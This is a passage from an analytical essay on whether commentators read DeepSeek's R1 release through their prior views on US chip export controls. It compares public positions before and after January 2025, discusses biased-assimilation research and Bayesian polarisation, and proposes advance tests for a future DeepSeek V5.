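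The result would mean different things depending on how DeepSeek got there:

| What happens with V5 | How the argument would shift |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek pretrains it on Ascend, and it comes within about seven months of the best American models | Strongly against the view that chip controls can widen the gap, and towards Huang's warning about lost customers |
| DeepSeek pretrains it on Ascend, but it arrives late or well behind | Towards Amodei and RAND, who expected weaker chips to hold China back |
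| DeepSeek returns to Nvidia chips, as it reportedly did for R2 | Against the claim that China can already do without Nvidia, and also against the claim that the new rule has closed the routes to its chips |
| DeepSeek uses Ascend only for post-training | Very little, since outsiders already believe Ascend can do this |

Even a strong V5 trained on Ascend would not settle how much the controls had added to China's drive to make its own chips.

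V5 would be useful as evidence only if DeepSeek disclosed the type and number of chips and the hours they ran, as it did for V3. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, DePue's method offers a partial check. Surviving values that match an Nvidia layout would cast doubt on a claim that DeepSeek had used only Ascend chips. Finding none would prove nothing, because DeepSeek now knows where to look and could overwrite them before release.

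## Whether people read the event by what they already believed

Amodei called for strong export controls two weeks before R1 came out, and nine days after the release he argued that they had become more important. Nvidia attacked the newest controls a week before the release, and on the day its shares crashed it said that DeepSeek's success showed the need for more of its chips. Both took R1 as support for a position that they already held and that suited their business.

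A rough way to test whether people saw in R1 what they wanted to see is to compare what they published before 20 January 2025 with what they wrote afterwards, and to look for anyone who changed their mind or spoke against their own interest. Even a close match would not prove wishful thinking, because careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Positions before and after

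On 6 January 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They called for strong export controls and predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They also wrote, in a passage that Allen read out on the CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework*, that the first nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage. Amodei's essay of 29 January repeated the policy and the reasoning, and predicted such AI by nearly the same date.

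Brookings had doubted the export controls for months before R1, which gave it a new argument against them. *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024), published that September, described smuggling and rented computing as two large leaks in the controls. It also warned that broader rules could damage American universities, where about three-quarters of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering are foreign. On 23 January, after R1 but before the crash, Brookings published *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). Its commentary of 29 January repeated the complaint about leaks and argued that the controls had a more fundamental flaw, because scarcity fosters innovation.

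The two Brookings arguments are also in tension. If Chinese companies could easily smuggle or rent the chips they wanted, they were not very short of chips, and scarcity explains less of what DeepSeek achieved. Both arguments can hold if companies could get some chips this way at a high price, but the commentary did not estimate how much scarcity remained.

On 13 January, Nvidia called the Diffusion Framework "misguided" and credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation of America's strength in AI (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*). Two weeks later, after its share price fell 17%, the company said that DeepSeek's work showed how useful its chips were for the Chinese market and that serving DeepSeek's users would take more of them (The Edge Malaysia, 2025, *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*).

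Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had less at stake. In *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*, a Bloomberg column of 9 January about V3, Cowen (2025) wrote that American policy had made it harder for China to use the best chips but had also sped up the development of AI that can do without them. He thought it remained to be seen whether the trade-off was good. About two weeks later he posted part of the column on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?* (2025), and explained that he had waited because he thought it would make more sense to people later.

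The table sets these four beside eight others.

| Who | Before 20 January 2025 | Reading of R1 | Interest at stake | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 6 January 2025: strong controls are needed | Controls matter more than before | Sells models that compete with DeepSeek's | Same policy, but by May 2026 a more modest goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months |
| Huang, Nvidia | 13 January 2025: Nvidia attacks the Diffusion Framework | The world needs more Nvidia chips; by May 2025, controls are a failure | Sells chips, including to China | Firmer by December 2025 |
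| Brookings | September 2024: controls leak | Controls may be speeding China up | Receives donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft | None known |
| Cowen | 9 January 2025: controls slowed China's use of the best chips but sped up efficient AI | The same column, reposted | None obvious | None known |
| Nadella, Microsoft | 3 January 2025: Microsoft plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year | Cheaper AI will be used far more | Had to justify that spending | None known |
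| Altman, OpenAI | September 2024: OpenAI releases o1 without its weights | OpenAI's lead will shrink, and it was wrong about open models | Sells access to closed models | Two open-weight models in August 2025 |
| LeCun, Meta | July 2024: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 | Open models are overtaking closed ones | His employer published its models | None known |
| Andreessen, investor | June 2023: America must beat China at AI, and open models should spread freely | A Sputnik moment, and a gift to the world | Invests in AI companies | None: his firm signed the 2026 letter for open models |
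| Bengio | Late 2024: competition tempts developers to neglect risk | A closer race, usually bad for safety | Reputation as a leading voice on AI risk | None known |
| China's Foreign Ministry | 14 January 2025: Washington overstretches the idea of national security | The same complaint, about bans on DeepSeek | Wants American restrictions lifted | October 2026: China proposes limits on exporting its own models |
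| Liang, DeepSeek | July 2024: the chip ban is the problem, and money is not | Computing is still China's biggest gap | Needs chips | Raised outside money for the first time in July 2026 |
| Trump | 2020: his first administration cuts Huawei off from TSMC | A wake-up call, though cheaper AI is welcome | Wants a trade deal with China | Restricted the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it and the H200 |

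Ten of the twelve interpreted R1 in line with what they or their organisations had previously said or done. Altman is the clear exception. Trump's reaction is hard to classify, since a wake-up call is compatible with almost any policy. Andreessen's reaction matches his earlier views most closely. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that the United States must stop China from dominating AI and that open-source AI should be free to spread. Each of his two posts about R1 matches one of these positions.

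The count overstates the case, though, because only people with a published position can appear in such a table, and they tend to be advocates. Someone who had never thought about chip controls and decided in the last week of January that they were useless would be missing. The observers Ball described, who took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, are probably the largest group of people whose minds R1 changed, and few of them had published a position before its release.

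Institutions are harder to assess than individuals because different people write for them. At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* (2024) observed four months before R1 that China kept building state-of-the-art AI despite the controls. A month after R1, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025), in CNAS's *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, emphasised China's covert efforts to get round the controls and steal American secrets. The difference could reflect a change of emphasis at CNAS or just the views of different writers. Brookings, too, attributes each commentary to its authors alone, so its row is weaker evidence than Amodei's or Cowen's.

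Some people also had good reason not to change their views, because they had already absorbed most of the news. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation, and Anthropic had noticed it at once. Cowen was writing about V3 itself. Neither had much to learn from R1, so their consistency is poor evidence of bias. But it is then puzzling that Amodei, who described DeepSeek's models as an expected point on a falling cost curve, wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". An expected event should not change an estimate much. The most charitable reading is that DeepSeek's engineers had proved so good that chips were now one of the few advantages the United States had left.

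### Who moved, and why

Altman's replies on Reddit on 31 January are the best example of someone interpreting R1 against his own interest. He called it a very good model and said that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. His admission about open models was more guarded than the headlines suggested, because in the full reply, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he added that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority".

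R1 was probably only part of the reason OpenAI reconsidered its closed approach. AI industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found a fully closed approach harder to justify as competitors caught up. Admitting that its lead was narrowing was also useful to OpenAI, which cited the narrowing lead in its requests to the White House in March 2025, because a company has a stronger case for help against a rival that is close behind.

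On the day of the crash, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described something like a change of mind. He wrote in AEI's *AI's Emerging Paradox* that DeepSeek's work suggested access to chips "might not be as constraining as previously thought", though he did not say who had thought so. The same article describes Huawei obtaining advanced chips through intermediaries and SMIC making them at a price 50% above TSMC's, so he already believed that China could get round the controls at some cost. R1 seems to have strengthened that belief.

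Amodei also changed his account on one point, though he still supported export controls. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies, countering the argument that scarcity had made it inventive. A year later, with the Trump administration about to let the H200 into China, he told an interviewer that the heads of Chinese companies said explicitly that the chip embargo was holding them back (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Liang had said this in July 2024, before Amodei's essay. Conditions may have changed between Amodei's two statements, since the stronger rules of October 2023 would have begun to hurt only as older stockpiles wore out. But in both years his description supported the controls.

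The US government made the largest policy reversals, but they had little to do with anyone's assessment of DeepSeek. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that current and former officials said export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations, and that the National Security Council had lost much of its expertise. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse export licences for chips like the H200 and began to review applications case by case, according to Kozlowskyj's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (2026). An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations called the new rule incoherent because it acknowledged serious security risks in such exports while creating a way to approve them.

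### Biased assimilation

Psychologists call one form of seeing what you want to see biased assimilation. The term comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 undergraduates. Half supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it.

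One study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found the opposite. The researchers switched the results for half the students, so the before-and-after comparison supported deterrence for one half and counted against it for the other. Any difference in how the students rated a method therefore had to come from its result. The students first saw a short summary of the finding and then a fuller account with criticisms and the investigators' replies.

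Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence as better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it had used, and opponents did the reverse. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups reported that their opinions had become stronger. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that judging a surprising study more strictly can be sensible when earlier evidence is good. The mistake, they argued, was to use a belief to decide which evidence to trust and then count that evidence as extra support for the same belief.

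Later work has given more support to the 1979 finding that people rate evidence by what they already believe than to the finding that reading it hardens their opinions. The students in that experiment estimated how far their own views had shifted. Miller and colleagues (1993) found much less polarisation when they measured attitudes before and after reading than when they asked people to describe the change. The 1979 experiment also gave every student both studies, so it could not show the effect of either one alone. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock randomly varied the evidence people received, including evidence about the death penalty. On average, people moved towards the evidence they had read, even when it contradicted their views.

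If that result carries over to R1, an opponent of chip controls who read Amodei's essay would probably have become slightly more favourable to them, and a supporter who read the Brookings commentary slightly less favourable. The two would still have disagreed. Small private shifts like these can happen without any change in public positions, so a table of published statements cannot detect them.

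Biased assimilation would show most clearly if people held welcome claims to a lower standard than unwelcome ones, and the evidence from January 2025 is mixed. Brookings made its argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate and mentioned the unproven suspicion that the company had hidden some of its computing power. Amodei accepted the $5.6 million cost figure, although it would have been easier for him to doubt it, and praised V3's engineering.

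The House Select Committee on China hedged its claims about distillation and chips in its April 2025 report. Nine months later, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, it cited that report as support for the unqualified claim that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property from frontier U.S. AI firms" and runs on restricted chips (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Letters to officials are usually blunter than reports, and the committee had some new evidence about military procurement, but it dropped the qualifications without any new proof of copying or smuggling. In the same letter, the committee conceded that nothing in the public record had marked DeepSeek as a military contractor when Nvidia was giving it technical support.

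### How careful people can move apart

Two people can also reach opposite conclusions without any bias. Suppose both start out 50% confident that the controls work. When R1 appears, each should revise that figure by asking how likely such a model was if the controls worked and how likely it was if they didn't. Writing *W* for "the controls work" and *R* for R1's release, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

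$$P(W \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(R \mid W)\,P(W) + P(R \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

The first observer thinks working controls would push a Chinese company towards a cheap, efficient model, and that without them it would more likely train a much larger one. She gives R1 a probability of 0.6 if the controls work and 0.3 if they don't. The second thinks working controls would keep Chinese companies well behind, so he gives it 0.2 if they work and 0.5 if they don't.

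| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before R1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of R1 if the controls work | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of R1 if they don't | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after R1 | 67% | 29% |
| Confidence if no such model had appeared | 36% | 62% |

The two began with the same opinion of the controls, so that opinion cannot explain why they reached different conclusions about the release. They disagree about what would show that the controls are working or failing, and much of that disagreement is about what "working" means. The first judges the controls by China's total computing power and the second by the quality of its best model.

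*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, analyzes when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. If people agree on how likely the evidence is under each possibility, their beliefs must move in the same direction. They can move apart when the evidence also depends on something else people disagree about. For R1, that might be whether DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted, or how much it had learned from OpenAI's models.

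The last row of the table shows that anyone who became more confident after seeing R1 should have become less confident if it had not appeared. The first observer must be willing to say that she would have doubted the controls more if no Chinese company had come near o1 by January 2025. It is hard to imagine many supporters saying so. Amodei avoids part of the difficulty because he was mostly arguing that the controls had become more important, not that they worked. But he also read DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that they were working, and the same test applies to that claim. It also applies to Brookings, since a commentator who blames the controls for DeepSeek's success should have given them some credit if DeepSeek had failed.

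### A disputed fact that changed nobody's conclusion

In the week of the crash, Rush Doshi, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sorted the commentators into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips. The hypers thought it had obtained chips despite the controls or innovated around them, or probably both, and that the controls were a mistake either way.

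The argument over secret chips looked like the sort of factual question that could settle something. But people on both sides could fit either answer to their conclusion, and commentators made all four of these arguments:

| | If DeepSeek had many barred chips | If DeepSeek told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of the controls | The controls leak | Scarcity made its engineers inventive |
| Supporters of the controls | Good models still need the best chips, so close the leaks | The H800 was legal, so Washington acted too late |

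Each of the four arguments is reasonable by itself, but a fact and its opposite cannot both make the same conclusion more likely. Someone who would have opposed the export controls whatever chips DeepSeek had can still be right, but the chips are not a reason for that position.

The two sides have not moved closer since. A 2026 essay in Lawfare called the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed under them. It also cited the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, from under 2% of token traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models. Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 took the opposite view. People who agree about what evidence means tend to converge as it accumulates, so eighteen months without convergence suggests either that the two sides still disagree about what the evidence means or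 that some people are defending a conclusion they had already reached.

### Activists on Bluesky

Public figures are a small and unusual sample. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* comes closest to showing how ordinary people with opposed views responded. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder used published lists of accounts to follow on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, to form two groups: 349 accounts from lists that promoted AI and 588 from lists that opposed it. They collected every post from January and February 2025 that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek".

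They then adapted a model of how diseases spread to separate accounts that took up the subject because of outside news from those that picked it up from people they followed. An account counted as active for a day after it mentioned DeepSeek. To measure the effect of the news, the researchers looked at accounts that followed nobody who was active. Among these, pro-AI activists were 111.7 times as likely to start posting about DeepSeek on 27 January as in a quiet period, and anti-AI activists were 109.6 times as likely.

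Discussion then spread differently. The model gives each group a number, *R*<sub>0</sub>, for how readily talk passes from account to account:

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

Here *β* is the rate at which talk passes along each link between accounts, *γ* is the rate at which accounts fall silent, and *λ*<sub>max</sub> measures how well the network's links can carry it. Discussion can grow by itself when *R*<sub>0</sub> is above 1 and dies out below 1 unless more news arrives. At the peak of activity, *R*<sub>0</sub> was 1.81 among the pro-AI activists and 1.08 among the anti-AI activists. About half of the difference came from closer connections among the pro-AI accounts, and half from how readily they passed the subject on. Pro-AI activity peaked almost three days after the crash, and anti-AI activity peaked after a day and a half.

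The near-equal response to the news is mild evidence against a bias toward ignoring unwelcome events. It does not bear on biased assimilation, because the study measured the volume of discussion, not its content. A post praising R1 and a post celebrating Nvidia's losses each counted once. Being on an anti-AI list also does not show what someone thought of DeepSeek, since an opponent of AI might have dreaded a cheaper model or been delighted to see OpenAI undercut.

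The figures are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Only about 70 pro-AI accounts and 94 anti-AI accounts mentioned DeepSeek, and the researchers give no ranges of uncertainty. The ratios measure the rise over a quiet period, so they depend partly on how much each group was already discussing DeepSeek. AI researchers had a ratio of only 18.9, probably because many of them had been discussing it before. The similarity between 111.7 and 109.6 may be partly chance.

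*Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) measured the tone of 46,649 posts and comments from a Reddit forum devoted to the company. Software that scores the emotional words in a text classed 47% of posts as positive and 24% as negative. But people who join a forum about a product tend to like it, and this one was almost inactive before R1, so there are no earlier opinions to compare. The Weibo studies also lack a record of earlier opinions. To test for biased assimilation, researchers would have had to ask the same people about chip controls or AI progress before and after the release, which meant starting before anyone knew it would matter.

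### What people could write down in advance

Careful disagreement and biased assimilation look alike after the event. A careful reasoner can say beforehand how likely a result is if her view is right and how likely if it is wrong, and she keeps to those estimates once she knows the result, whereas someone protecting a conclusion changes them.

Supporters and critics of the export controls could agree on a test before DeepSeek releases V5. Suppose a supporter is 70% confident that the controls can widen the gap between American and Chinese models, and a critic is 30% confident. The test is whether DeepSeek pretrains V5 on Huawei's chips and comes within seven months of the best American model. Both give this outcome a probability of 10% if the controls can widen the gap and 40% if they can't.

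| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence beforehand | 70% | 30% |
| If V5 passes the test | 37% | 10% |
| If it does not | 78% | 39% |

They still disagree afterwards, but they move in the same direction, and a strong V5 would reduce the supporter's confidence by almost half. If she then said that such a model had been just as likely all along, because Chinese companies copy American ones, she would be changing the 0.1 after seeing the result. New facts can justify raising the 0.1, such as evidence that DeepSeek had secretly used Nvidia chips. So the two should also list in advance the excuses they would accept and the evidence each would need.

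Some of the forecasts made since R1 partly meet this standard. Amodei expected fewer companies to be able to make good reasoning models, and when Chinese companies continued to make them, Anthropic put much of the blame on distillation. By then it had new evidence from accounts it had caught distilling its models. But Amodei had not said beforehand that copying could defeat his prediction, so outsiders cannot tell whether distillation was a foreseeable exception or an explanation added later to save the prediction. Anthropic's forecast of Huawei's chip output meets the standard better because it has numbers and dates, though the company has not said what it would conclude if Huawei exceeded the forecast.

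A simpler check for statements already made is to ask whether the writer would have judged the evidence the same way if it had shown the opposite. In a follow-up to the 1979 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found that having students ask themselves this question about a study reduced the bias in their ratings, whereas an instruction to be fair and impartial did not. Few people who wrote about R1 had published anything that would let a reader apply this check to them. Cowen came nearest. Eleven days before the release, he named a benefit and a drawback of the controls and left open which was greater, but he did not say what evidence would decide it.
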